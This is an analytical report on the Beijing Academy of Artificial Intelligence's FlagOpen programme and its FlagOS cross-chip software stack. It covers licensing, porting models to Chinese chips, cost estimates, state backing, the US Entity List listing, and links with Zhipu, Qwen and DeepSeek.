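# FlagOpen, BAAI's open-source strategy and China's AI labs

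## What FlagOpen is and what it shares

FlagOpen is an open-source programme for large AI models run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. BAAI uses it to publish software, training data, tests and some models, which other developers can use in their own work. FlagOpen's main focus is now FlagOS, a software stack that lets the same model run on chips from many makers.

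BAAI was founded in November 2018. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption* (Jiang, 2024) reported that the Beijing municipality and China's science ministry backed it from the start. Its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. In 2021 it launched Wudao 1, which Jiang calls the country's first large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language). Several of the Wudao researchers now lead AI start-ups. BAAI still trains its own models, many of them small and specialised. By mid-2026 it had 169 models and 122 datasets on Hugging Face, the site where most AI developers share them.

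BAAI launched FlagOpen on 28 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. Cheng (2023), in *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom*, listed four parts (algorithms, data, tools and evaluation) and reported the aim of building a Linux for large models. Linux is the free operating system that runs much of the internet and that no single company owns. Huang Tiejun, then the head of BAAI, drew the contrast with Android, and with any open source "controlled by a certain enterprise". One project from each part gives an idea of the range:

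- Algorithms: FlagAI is a toolkit for training, adapting and deploying models. It gives developers ready access to more than 30 of them, including BAAI's own language model, Aquila.
- Data: FlagData is a collection of Python code for preparing training data.
- Tools: FlagPerf measures how fast different AI chips run standard models. It could just as well sit under evaluation. BAAI designed it together with hardware and software vendors, some of whose products it tests. MindSpore's *Ascend AI Works with FlagOpen to Promote Foundation Model Ecosystem Innovation*, an account from Huawei's side, reports "excellent performance" for Huawei's Ascend chips on an image-recognition network but gives no numbers.
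- Evaluation: FlagEval tests the models themselves. It began with language models in 2023 and had added video, audio and school-subject exams by mid-2024.

### Three things that people call open

People use "open source" for at least three different things in AI, and FlagOpen contains all of them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and adapt. The developer need not reveal how it made the model. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the code, and either the data or enough information about it, under a free licence, so that an outsider could study and rebuild the model. Shared infrastructure is the software, data and tests that many developers use, rather than a finished model. A company can build on it while keeping its own model completely closed.

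FlagOpen's BGE-M3, part of BAAI's BGE family, is an embedding model that turns a passage of text into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings by comparing lists. On its model card, the question "What is BGE M3?" scores 0.63 for similarity with a sentence describing the model and 0.35 with a description of an older search method. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model with almost no conditions. BAAI published the weights, the code and data for fine-tuning (the last stage of training), and two versions of the model from earlier stages.

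BAAI released much more than the weights of BGE-M3. The model scores five out of six on a openness checklist in *BAAI/bge-m3*, its entry on MTEB, a public leaderboard for embedding models. The checklist covers weights, licence, training code, training data, paper and model card. BAAI started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from Facebook, extended it to handle longer texts and trained it further in several stages. The model card links the training data only for the final stage, so an outsider can repeat the fine-tuning but would need earlier data, some of which was never BAAI's, to rebuild the whole model. Whether BGE-M3 counts as open-source AI in the strict sense depends on how much one accepts descriptions of training data in place of the data itself.

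Licensing is more complicated for the CCI datasets, which are large collections of mostly web text for training language models. BAAI's *CCI3-Data* is under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. To download its successor, CCI4.0, users must hand over contact details, accept conditions and comply with a separate usage agreement. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws its Chinese text from earlier collections such as WanJuan and BAAI's own WuDaoCorpora, and its English web text from Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of a public crawl of the web. Each source had its own terms. According to the *CCI4.0-M2 v1 Dataset Documentation*, BAAI put the material with clean licences in one package and the material with mixed or awkward licences in an "Extra" package. The terms of MAP-CC, one of the Chinese sources, forbid commercial use and the sharing of modified versions.

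For Nemotron-CC, BAAI releases only metadata and its own quality scores. English makes up 85% of the base collection and most of that comes from Nemotron-CC, so users have to get the text of the largest single component elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to respect Nemotron-CC's licence, but it makes "open-source dataset" a poor description of CCI4.0. "Shared infrastructure" is a much better one, because fourteen organisations contributed Chinese data, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, several of which compete to sell models.

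FlagGems is open-source software in the ordinary sense. It is a library of operators, the basic computations such as matrix multiplication that make up a model, and all of it is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to FlagOS's *FlagGems* page. It has no weights or training data, so the argument about what a model's developer must disclose doesn't apply. A laboratory can use it to train a closed model without having to give BAAI any code in return.

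### From FlagOpen to FlagOS

In June 2024 BAAI presented FlagOpen 2.0, now with five parts: models, data, algorithms, evaluation and system. The system part, FlagOS, was new. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) describes it as a kind of operating system for computing clusters, with a scheduler to share out the machines, a tool to diagnose faults, FlagPerf, the training framework FlagScale and two operator libraries. BAAI reported that more than 50 teams had already used FlagOS, on eight types of chip and over 4,600 accelerator cards. The operator library FlagGems covered 66 of the 127 operators that mainstream language and multimodal models needed, and BAAI expected it to cover all 127 by the end of the year.

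FlagOS 1.5 followed in 2025. A FlagOS overview from before version 2.0 lists four core modules: FlagGems, FlagScale, a compiler called FlagTree and a communication library called FlagCX. The cluster scheduler and the fault-finder are no longer on the list. FlagOS had begun as software for running a data centre, but by then it was mainly software for moving models between chips.

FlagOS 2.0 came out on 27 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, with 23 institutions as joint developers, according to CCTV+'s *AI open-source system FlagOS 2.0 released at ZGC Forum* (2026). Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, described the goal there as a "unified, open-source intermediate layer" between models and hardware. The release included plugins for popular AI frameworks, a module for robotics and a set of skills for coding agents. BAAI released version 2.2 on 30 September 2026. According to BAAI's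 press text, *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026), this version adds a debugger that works across chips, a tool for compressing models and a compiler for the ARM processors found in laptops.

The names are confusing, and they partly reflect where the code is kept on GitHub, the site where programmers publish and maintain it. BAAI uses "FlagOpen" for the whole initiative, and in 2025 its *FlagOpen* account held 24 repositories, including the BGE code, FlagData, FlagGems and FlagScale. FlagAI-Open is a separate account for the FlagAI toolkit and the Aquila models. LF AI & Data, a foundation under the Linux Foundation, hosts the toolkit. By 2026 BAAI was describing FlagAI-Open in the same words as FlagOpen. FlagOS has its own account, which listed FlagGems, FlagScale and FlagPerf by late 2025. FlagOS also presents itself as the joint creation of more than ten organisations, including chip companies,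 rather than of BAAI alone, but its WeChat account is still called FlagOpen. The simplest reading is that FlagOpen is the programme, FlagOS is the system software that grew out of it, and FlagAI-Open is an older branch for models and algorithms.

### How FlagOS carries a model to a new chip

When a model runs, the chip executes a long series of operators. Each operator needs an efficient program for that type of chip. Nvidia has spent years supplying such programs through CUDA, its programming platform, and most AI software was built on it. A company with a new chip starts without such programs or a body of software built for its chip.

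FlagOS tries to get around the problem by writing operators in Triton, a programming language that hides much of the low-level detail of a graphics chip. *TritonBench* (2025), a test of how well language models write Triton code, has a simple example that adds two lists of numbers. It splits the operator into a kernel, which runs on the chip, and a wrapper, which lets ordinary Python code call the kernel. If each list has a million entries and the programmer picks a block size of 1,024, the wrapper launches 977 copies of the kernel. Each copy works out where its block begins, loads that block of both lists, adds them and writes the result back to memory. The last block has only 576 entries, so a mask stops that copy from going past the end of the lists. The kernel doesn't refer to any particular maker's chip.

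Now suppose a developer wants to serve a new language model on a chip that the model's creators never used. The developer works with vLLM, a common framework for answering requests from many users at once. Roughly, this happens:

1. A plugin connects vLLM to FlagOS, so the developer can keep working in the familiar framework. FlagOS's *Documentation* lists counterparts for Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, which people use for training, and for verl, which handles reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
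2. FlagGems supplies the operators. It registers them with PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write models, so a call for a matrix multiplication goes to the Triton version and the model's own code stays as it was.
3. FlagTree compiles the Triton code into instructions for the chip at hand. It is a fork of the original Triton compiler, with support for many chips in one repository.
4. If the model is too large for one chip, FlagCX moves data between chips. It uses each maker's own communication functions where it can, and it can also link chips of different makes.
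5. FlagScale organises the whole job, whether training or inference (running the finished model). Up to early 2026 it also held the code for individual chips. With version 1.0.0, as FlagOS's *FlagScale* page announced in March, the developers moved that code out into the plugins.

Sometimes the weights need converting too, because a chip lacks the number format in which the developer released the model or has too little memory. The compression tool in FlagOS 2.2 converts the weights to a format that the chip supports, and BAAI reports that it cut one large Qwen model from 751 to 382 gigabytes. Another tool, FlagRelease, migrates, checks and publishes the adapted version. With these tools, BAAI says it has brought new models to as many as 12 chips within a day, a practice known as Day-0 adaptation. It adds that performance still needs testing under real workloads.

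### Why 120 ports do not become 22

A common layer is useful partly because it reduces the work of adapting models to chips. Adapting ten models to twelve kinds of chip separately takes 10 × 12 = 120 ports, while connecting each model and each chip once to a shared layer takes only 10 + 12 = 22 connections. The advantage grows as models and chips are added. An eleventh model, for example, needs one more connection instead of twelve more ports.

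In practice nobody gets to 22, because connecting a chip takes more than one job. Triton code that runs correctly on a chip may still run slowly. In the addition example, the best block size depends on how much fast memory the chip has and how it divides up work, so a value that suits one maker's hardware can leave another's underused. FlagOS's developers therefore optimise selected FlagGems operators by hand.

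There is decent evidence that the loss in speed can be small after tuning. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) compared Triton with XeTLA, a library Intel optimised for peak performance, on one of Intel's data-centre chips. On matrix multiplications in sizes taken from Meta's Llama models, Triton averaged 96% of XeTLA's speed in one set of tests and 94% in another. But those results used a new compiler design, and the experimenters gave Triton and XeTLA the same settings, including block sizes. The results show how fast Triton can be after careful work on one chip, but not that a kernel written for Nvidia will reach 95% of an optimised library's speed on twelve others.

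Other work remains. New models often bring new operators, and BAAI wrote eight extra ones for a single recent Qwen model. According to the installation guide for FlagOS's *vllm-plugin-FL*, users must choose an adaptor for their type of chip, and Huawei's Ascend requires additional steps. The plugin for TransformerEngine can use the FlagOS version of an operator, the chip maker's version or PyTorch's, and it switches to another if one fails. That is sensible engineering, but it also means that some of the old chip-by-chip work remains.

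Suppose that tuning the operators for each chip takes as much effort as four ports, a number invented for illustration. The shared layer then takes 22 + 12 × 4 = 70 units of work instead of 22. That is still well below the 120 for separate porting, but the saving falls from about four-fifths to about two-fifths. If tuning took more than eight ports' worth of effort per chip, the shared layer would take more work than separate porting. Reuse increases the saving, because tuning effort depends on the number of chips and operators. If ten more models arrive that use mostly the same operators, separate porting rises to 240 units, while the shared route rises only to 80.

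So a lot depends on how good the common operators are, and the figures are BAAI's own. In its FlagOS 2.2 press text, BAAI counts 1,454 operators, up from 564 in the previous version. This total isn't comparable with FlagGems's 2024 target of 127, which covered what mainstream models needed, because it spans nine libraries and includes operators for scientific computing. BAAI also reports that operators became about 27% faster overall, in tests of more than a thousand of them on chips from ten makers. A whole model will usually speed up less than its operators do, since it also spends time on scheduling and moving data between chips.

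KernelGen is a tool that uses AI to write operators. FlagOS's *Release Notes* for its first version describe a fixed sequence: produce a reference answer, generate a Triton kernel, test whether the kernel is correct, then test how fast it is. For the 2.2 release, KernelGen produced 765 new operators. Of these, 416 (54%) passed accuracy tests on at least five Chinese chips and ran there at 80% or more of the speed of the chip's native version. This test is fairly forgiving, because KernelGen supports nine chips and an operator can pass on five and fail on the rest. The other 349 fell short on accuracy, speed or number of chips, and engineers have to repair them or use the chip maker's own version.

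## Why BAAI chose open infrastructure, and what the state contributes

Since 2023 BAAI's leaders have argued, in speeches, interviews and statements, against leaving AI to closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Large models are basic infrastructure, like electricity or computer processors.
2. No single company should control infrastructure of this kind.
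3. A common layer of software saves companies from repeating each other's work and from depending on CUDA.

The conclusion is that an institute like BAAI should build things for everyone to use rather than a closed model of its own. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others, and it leaves out who pays for this work.

### Models as infrastructure

In a Shanghai lecture in June 2023, which appeared in Wenhui Bao's *大模型引领AI新十年，如何潮涨不落* (2023), Lin Yonghua said that base models mattered as much to AI as the CPU does to a computer. Developers train these models on general text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. One of her reasons was cost. A base model with 30 billion parameters cost about 20 million yuan, including staff, data and computing, and one with more than 100 billion cost 40 million or more. Another was that whatever a company builds on a base model inherits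 its knowledge, its abilities and many of its faults.

It would be wasteful for dozens of companies to pay for this separately, and in 2023 Chinese companies had few open models to build on. Developers in China released 11 open language models between January and May 2023, but only one was licensed for commercial use. Of the 39 released abroad, 16 were. Lin concluded that a non-profit like BAAI should release base models in Chinese and English that any business could use.

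Lin's case for open models was partly a case for Chinese ones, because she also wanted the models to comply with Chinese data rules. More than 99% of BAAI's Chinese training text came from websites in China, which register with the government, and she gave this as a reason to trust the content.

Later, in March 2025, BAAI called AI "a shared resource for humanity, akin to electricity", as Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

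Neither comparison shows that AI should be open. Intel and AMD keep their processor designs private, but anyone can buy the chips. Power companies charge for electricity, usually under a regulator. If AI is like either, people should be able to get it reliably and at a fair price, and a closed model with a cheap API might provide that. Lin's point about cost is better because it doesn't need the analogy. One published base model spares other companies the expense of training their own.

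But the shortage she described has ended. By 2026 BAAI was adapting models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu to new chips, so businesses no longer needed BAAI to supply the base model. That may be one reason BAAI shifted its effort towards FlagOS, though it hasn't said so.

### Linux rather than Android

At the launch of FlagOpen, Huang Tiejun contrasted Linux with Android to make a point about control. Google publishes most of Android's code but decides what goes into each version, and phone makers who want Google's apps must accept its terms. Many competing companies contribute to Linux, and Huang likewise wanted software "developed by everyone in the open source community", according to China Daily.

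By this standard, a company's open-weight model is closer to Android. Users can keep the version they downloaded, but the company decides whether to release another.

Android does run on most of the world's phones, though, partly because one company had a reason to spend heavily on it. Matt White, chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation, took the opposite view at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Huanqiu's *WAIC 2026｜全球机构共同推动人工智能开放计算“众智”合作，打造全球 AI 普惠算力生态底座* (2026), he argued that for fifty years open components joined by open standards have beaten closed systems in every generation of computing. CUDA does not fit this theory well, because Nvidia controls both the chips and the software, and CUDA is still the leading system.

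Who controls FlagOS also matters. BAAI started it and leads it with a long list of partners, but the list doesn't show who decides which code goes in. By Huang's own account, that is what separates Linux from Android. BAAI is still an owner, though as an institute with no chips to sell, it may be a better one than a company.

### Duplicated work and CUDA

Lin's recent arguments are mostly about hardware. In Shanghai, she gave three reasons for a common software layer: buyers with more chips to choose from pay less, chip makers who can rely on shared software are freer to try new designs, and hardware stays useful for longer. She emphasized the third reason most. More than 80% of installed AI computing capacity uses chip models first deployed at least a year ago, while developers build new AI models for the newest chips, so older machines increasingly stand idle.

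In an October 2026 interview with Gao (2026), *AI·具身会客厅|对话智源研究院副院长林咏华*, Lin said that companies write off AI hardware over five years, but new models arrive every month. A leading model developer used to need a separate team for each chip maker, sometimes with engineers working on site. Now, she said, a small FlagOS team can do the work for many chips. A chip maker needs one or two engineers for two or three weeks to connect its product to the main AI frameworks, and the FlagOS community then maintains the connection.

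BAAI's best example of extending a chip's life is Huawei's Ascend 910B. BAAI reports in *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* that FlagOS roughly doubled the 910B's throughput on Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, from 8,520 to 17,360 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That figure includes input the system had already processed and stored, so the model didn't generate text twice as fast. BAAI also estimates that the computing costs 19% to 28% less than the price of a commercial service. The estimate counts only machine rental and assumes that the machines are fully loaded and can reuse 93% of the input. A company with less steady demand would save less, or nothing.

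Lin acknowledged to Gao that the industry has no standard way to measure these savings. She sees the obstacle to adoption as a lack of awareness rather than a problem with the technology, saying that few people outside a small circle understand what FlagOS offers and that many Chinese AI developers stay with CUDA out of habit.

Developers who already have Nvidia chips and working CUDA code probably have little reason to switch to FlagOS. They would have to do the work of switching, while much of the benefit would go to the makers of other chips. A shortage of Nvidia chips or a large enough saving would change that, but simply knowing about FlagOS would not.

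Even if Chinese AI developers no longer needed CUDA at all, they would still depend on foreign organisations in other ways. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议* that Chinese AI frameworks mostly build on foreign ones such as PyTorch, that the usual open-source licences come from American bodies, and that Chinese developers rely heavily on GitHub and Hugging Face. They also noted that people in China can't reach Hugging Face directly and that GitHub has restricted developers in Iran and Syria.

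FlagOS fits this description closely. It has ties to PyTorch, its code is on GitHub and its licence is American. Even Triton comes from OpenAI, which released it in 2021. BAAI publishes the adapted models on Hugging Face and on the Chinese site ModelScope.

Still, this dependence is milder than the one on Nvidia. A chip maker can stop selling chips, but nobody can take back open-source code that a developer already has. China could lose hosting, updates and a say in the projects' direction. FlagOS therefore reduces China's dependence but leaves it well short of independence.

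Unlike a company, BAAI doesn't have to earn back 20 million yuan from customers each time it trains a model. Long and colleagues found few commercial successes among open-source AI projects, many of which survive on donations, government funds or corporate sponsors. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, found a range of business strategies behind Chinese open-weight models and judged their long-term viability uncertain.

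BAAI's example supports the claim that a shared layer is useful to everyone and that no single company has enough reason to pay for all of it. Governments fund basic research on much the same grounds. The example doesn't show whether a company should open its own model.

### What the state provides

The science ministry and the Beijing city government set up BAAI under the Zhiyuan Action Plan, which shares BAAI's Chinese name. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) describes BAAI as a meeting place for universities and companies that receives funding and data from the government. Xu Qiang, the city's science and technology commissioner, listed four tasks for the plan, one of which was to build an open-source platform for Beijing and promote open-source algorithms. Open source was therefore part of the plan behind BAAI at least three years before FlagOpen.

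Much of the early support went to researchers. BAAI planned to recruit 300 leading Chinese AI researchers over three years, and gave them a generous stipend as well as money and data for their research. By January 2020 it had accepted 65, including four from the private sector. Huang said they could work on anything except subjects on a negative list that was not public.

The state is also involved in FlagOpen itself. China Daily reported at the launch in 2023 that, since 2021, FlagOpen had been part of a wider science ministry project to develop open-source platforms.

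FlagOS's clearest link to the state is with the Beijing city government. BAAI launched version 1.5 in September 2025 "with support from the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform", the city's economic planning body, according to Ecns.cn's *The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Computing Conference Held in Beijing* (2025). The report doesn't specify whether the support was money, computing time or something else. The commission, three other city bodies and the Haidian district government also guided the conference where BAAI launched it.

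That commission had helped write the city's AI policy a year earlier. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024) encourages large base models that are open source and "independently controllable", an official phrase for technology that China can run without relying on foreign suppliers. Companies and research teams compete for city grants of up to 50 million yuan for each major application project, enough for two of Lin's 30-billion-parameter models at 2023 prices.

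More money goes to the companies around FlagOS. Jiang reported in *Beijing pours tens of millions of dollars into fostering Nvidia-free AI ecosystem* that the Yizhuang development zone in Beijing is offering subsidies for an AI supply chain that uses only Chinese chips, operating systems and open-source frameworks. These subsidies are better seen as help for the market that FlagOS serves than as income for BAAI. The zone's aim is also narrower than BAAI's, because FlagOS runs on Nvidia's chips too.

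None of these accounts gives a budget for BAAI. DigiChina mentions government funding but gives no amount, and neither do the reports on FlagOpen and FlagOS. These sources are therefore not enough to work out what share of BAAI's money comes from the state, or how much of it goes to FlagOS.

### Is BAAI non-governmental?

BAAI describes itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution", according to Chen in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*, but "state-backed non-profit" is more accurate. A ministry and a city government founded BAAI, the government has funded it, and its main open-source programme belongs to a ministry project. Most people would take "non-governmental" to mean that an organisation is independent of the state in its origins and its money. BAAI fits the word only in a narrow sense. It is not a government department,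 private companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi backed it from the start, and its researchers seem to have had a lot of freedom.

It is much harder to tell whether the state directs BAAI's work. BAAI's goals match those of officials, who wanted open-source AI that could run on Chinese chips, so BAAI may have been delivering what they wanted. The negative list also shows that some subjects were off limits. However, in 2020 DigiChina summed up BAAI's approach as giving experts space and money and letting them work, within certain limits. In 2025, Long and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained that China had no specific plan for combining AI with open source. That complaint would be odd if officials had designed FlagOpen as part of a national strategy.

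The most likely explanation is that BAAI and its funders wanted similar things, so nobody had to give many orders. This is an inference, and the evidence about how BAAI chooses its projects is mostly from 2020. The funding is a fact, though the amount is unclear.

### The Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security alleged that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization". Specifically, it alleged that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

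Suppliers need a licence to provide BAAI with anything covered by US export rules, including some products made outside the United States, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The rules don't stop anyone from downloading what BAAI publishes.

The law requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". The bureau didn't publish those facts for BAAI, and it named no model, chip, contract or military customer. It gave slightly more detail about other organisations in the same notice, such as four companies that it linked to China's exascale supercomputers and to Sugon, a server maker already on the list. Because the allegation covers BAAI and Wisdom Technology together, it's unclear which of them allegedly developed chips. The two have addresses on the same floor of the same Beijing building, which suggests some connection between them.

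The Bureau of Industry and Security used different wording again in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), a press release from the same day. It accused BAAI and 11 other organisations of developing AI, supercomputers and chips for users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". This claim is about who the users were, and is weaker than saying BAAI built its models for defence. Many universities and technology companies have such users.

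BAAI said it was shocked, called the decision a mistake and demanded that Washington reverse it. In its defence, it cited its record of openness. Cheng reports the figures as about 200 models, nearly 100 datasets and more than 600 million model downloads, while Chen puts the downloads at nearly 600 million. The number of models also depends on what is counted, since BAAI had fewer on Hugging Face more than a year later.

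The public evidence neither proves nor refutes the allegation. These figures show that a great deal of BAAI's work is in the open, where American researchers can inspect and use it, but the bureau hadn't disputed that. An institute can publish hundreds of models and still do other work for the military, and an army can download a public model like anyone else. State funding doesn't settle the matter either, because a government that pays for AI research isn't necessarily paying for weapons.

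The committee of US departments that runs the list can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

### FlagOS abroad

The listing didn't isolate FlagOS. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, people from the Linux Foundation and Red Hat, both American, spoke at the same forum as Lin. So did Mehdi Snene, a senior adviser to the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. Huanqiu reported that Snene proposed a preparatory working group for a global open-computing programme that would pool scattered chips of different makes and offer them to developing countries for teaching and research. BAAI, Peking University, the Eclipse Foundation, a study group of the International Telecommunication Union and the African Union's scientific council, ASRIC, had joined or backed it.

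In 2025 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said Africa had under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and fewer than 1,000 graphics chips suitable for training AI models. China's small and medium-sized computing centres use only 10% to 15% of their capacity, and BAAI has been lending idle machines to African universities over the internet.

The UN programme's progress is less clear. According to *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026), a press account from October, BAAI, the UN's technology office, UNESCO and others launched a "Global Open Compute Initiative" in Paris in May 2025. Yet in July 2026 the working group was still preparing the programme's mission and inviting members. The partners may have announced the idea in Paris and only later begun to organise it, or one of the accounts may be wrong. "UN-linked" is therefore a safer description than "UN programme".

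The teacher training is further along. In April 2026 BAAI, Peking University and ASRIC brought 11 African university teachers, chosen from 131 applicants, to Beijing for two weeks. They studied chip architecture, compilers and training models across many machines, and did practical work on FlagOS. One of them, Kedir Yassin Hussen, then spent six days in May teaching colleagues and students at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, using computing power from FlagOS. A second course in October, supported by the UN Development Programme, had nearly 50 teachers from more than 30 countries.

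It is uncertain whether this will last, as Wang (2026) points out in *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?*. The course in Gondar currently runs on computers owned by others. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who runs an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University, said that when his students got access to the lab's own servers, demand rose so quickly that the lab needed staff and procedures to allocate time on them. He also said researchers spent more time on experiments than on turning results into services others could use. Khaled Ghedira, ASRIC's vice-chair, thought African institutions would need to take ownership of the training.

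BAAI has its own interest in open infrastructure. Lin told Gao that foreign customers who buy Nvidia chips are adding AMD and Qualcomm, and are considering Chinese chips. She presented FlagOS as a neutral platform on which a buyer can use any of them. FlagOS would also remove one of the main reasons not to buy Chinese chips, the lack of software for them. Teachers who learn on FlagOS will probably teach on it, just as many Chinese developers still use CUDA because they learned on it.

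## How FlagOpen relates to Zhipu, Qwen and DeepSeek

Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek make three of China's best-known families of open-weight models. BAAI has different dealings with each of them, and it helps to separate four relations:

- **Shared origin:** some of the lab's people or technology came from BAAI.
- **Supplier:** one side provides models, data or software that the other builds on, or gets the other's models running on more chips.
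- **User:** the lab runs FlagOpen's software in its own training or services.
- **Rival:** the two compete for the same developers.

| | Shared origin | Supplier | User | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes, through WuDao | BAAI ports GLM models | No known case | Barely |
| Qwen | No known link | Both ways, but mostly Alibaba to BAAI | No known case | Slightly |
| DeepSeek | No known link | BAAI tunes DeepSeek models | No known case; DeepSeek serves V4.1 Flash with its own software | Yes, in software more than in models |

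### Zhipu and WuDao

Zhipu began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor. Tang also led BAAI's WuDao project, which in June 2021 produced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Zhipu is older than WuDao and is not a BAAI spin-off, but Zhipu and BAAI shared a group of researchers and a model design. Researchers from Tsinghua and BAAI published the first GLM (General Language Model) in 2021, training it to fill in passages removed from a text. Zhipu still uses the GLM name for its models. FlagAI, BAAI's older toolkit, supports that early version as "WuDao GLM", with up to 10 billion parameters.

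The link today is more ordinary. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, and FlagOS's developers ported it to chips from Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon and Alibaba's chip company T-Head. The licence lets anyone do this, so the port isn't evidence of a special relationship.

FlagOS doesn't supply all the software in these ports either. The software package for the Moore Threads version includes FlagGems and a plugin, but its name lists the compiler FlagTree and the communication library FlagCX as "none". The launch script also turns off the FlagOS version of five operators, including ordinary matrix multiplication. Presumably the chip maker's or PyTorch's versions are used instead.

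### Checking a model after a port

A ported model can run without errors and still give worse answers, because chips round numbers differently and some operators may contain mistakes. FlagOS's developers therefore give the same tests to the port and to the original model on Nvidia chips.

FlagOS reported that the Moore Threads version scored 67.2 on MuSR, a set of story puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, compared with 69.2 for the original. Its result for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was still marked "Evaluating". FlagOS reported that the MetaX version scored 84.34 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85.85 for the original, but its MuSR evaluation was unfinished.

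These differences are small. The MetaX port got about three fewer of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right. On a test of that size, the standard error on a score near 85 is about 2.5 points, so a gap of 1.5 could easily be chance. The results make serious damage unlikely. But Zhipu designed GLM-5.2 for long tasks with up to a million tokens of context, and a fault that appears only with very long inputs would probably not show up on either test.

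Few people seem to have downloaded these versions from Hugging Face, which counted 39 downloads in a month for the Moore Threads port and 130 for the MetaX port. These counts understate use somewhat, since Chinese users can get the ports from ModelScope. But there can't be many potential users, because the Moore Threads port needs two servers and the MetaX port needs four.

### What the 910B example is worth

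BAAI's most detailed cost example is from the previous section, where FlagOS roughly doubled the throughput of GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer Zhipu model, on Huawei's Ascend 910B. For requests with 256,000 tokens of input, processed eight at a time, BAAI estimates in *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* that computing costs 59.27 yuan per million output tokens, including the accompanying input. The corresponding API price is 73.55 yuan.

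The arithmetic seems to go like this:

1. A server with eight 910Bs rents for 16,500 yuan a month. Three units read the input and one generates the output. If each unit is one server, the rent comes to 66,000 yuan a month.
2. A cost of 59.27 yuan then implies about 430 output tokens a second, or 54 for each of the eight requests.
3. Over 30 days that is about 1.1 billion output tokens. Dividing the rent by this total gives roughly 59 yuan per million.

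BAAI doesn't state the number of servers, but the reconstruction is probably right, because the same calculation for its longer test, with 512,000 input tokens, gives exactly the 60.9 tokens a second that BAAI measured.

BAAI assumes the servers run at full load. The rent stays the same however busy they are, so the same work costs more when they are less busy. To match the API price, the servers would have to be about 81% busy, day and night. At half load the cost would double to about 119 yuan, 61% more than the API.

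The assumption that the servers can reuse 93% of the input is plausible for a coding agent, which resends the same long history at every step, but not for a company whose requests have little in common. Such a company would need more computing to process its input, but API providers also usually charge more for new input, so the gap could widen or narrow.

Even with these assumptions, server rent isn't directly comparable to an API price, which also has to cover engineers, spare capacity for busy hours and, usually, some profit. A company that rents its own servers has to pay for the engineers and spare capacity itself. BAAI says a real decision should take full operating costs into account, and 19% is not a large margin to cover them.

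The example also shows how BAAI's help can hurt Zhipu, since a customer who can run GLM cheaply on old Huawei chips has less reason to buy access from Zhipu. Zhipu accepted that risk when it opened its weights, but FlagOS increases it.

### Qwen

Late on 12 August 2026, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, its first open model at the "Max" level, the top of the Qwen range. According to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Each expert layer has 512 small networks, called experts, and the model uses ten of them plus a shared one for each token.

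钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported that by the following afternoon, FlagOS's developers had the model running on chips from nine makers: T-Head, Nvidia, Moore Threads, Huawei, MetaX, Kunlunxin, Hygon, Tsingmicro and Enflame. It gave no speeds or test scores.

One reason for the short time is that the model reuses an older architecture. Qwen's Hugging Face entry for the model labels the architecture as Qwen3.5's, so much of the work on that family carries over. FlagOS's developers may also have had early access, since Lin Yonghua's description of Day-0 work to Gao suggests that they sometimes finish a port before the lab announces its model.

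Memory was the harder problem. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 4.8 terabytes, enough to fill 50 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. FlagOS's compression tool can convert the weights to one byte per parameter, which halves the memory they need.

Alibaba needs this help less than most companies. It owns T-Head, a large cloud business and ModelScope, the site where it announced the release. FlagOS helps Alibaba's models run on other companies' chips, which is useful but hardly essential.

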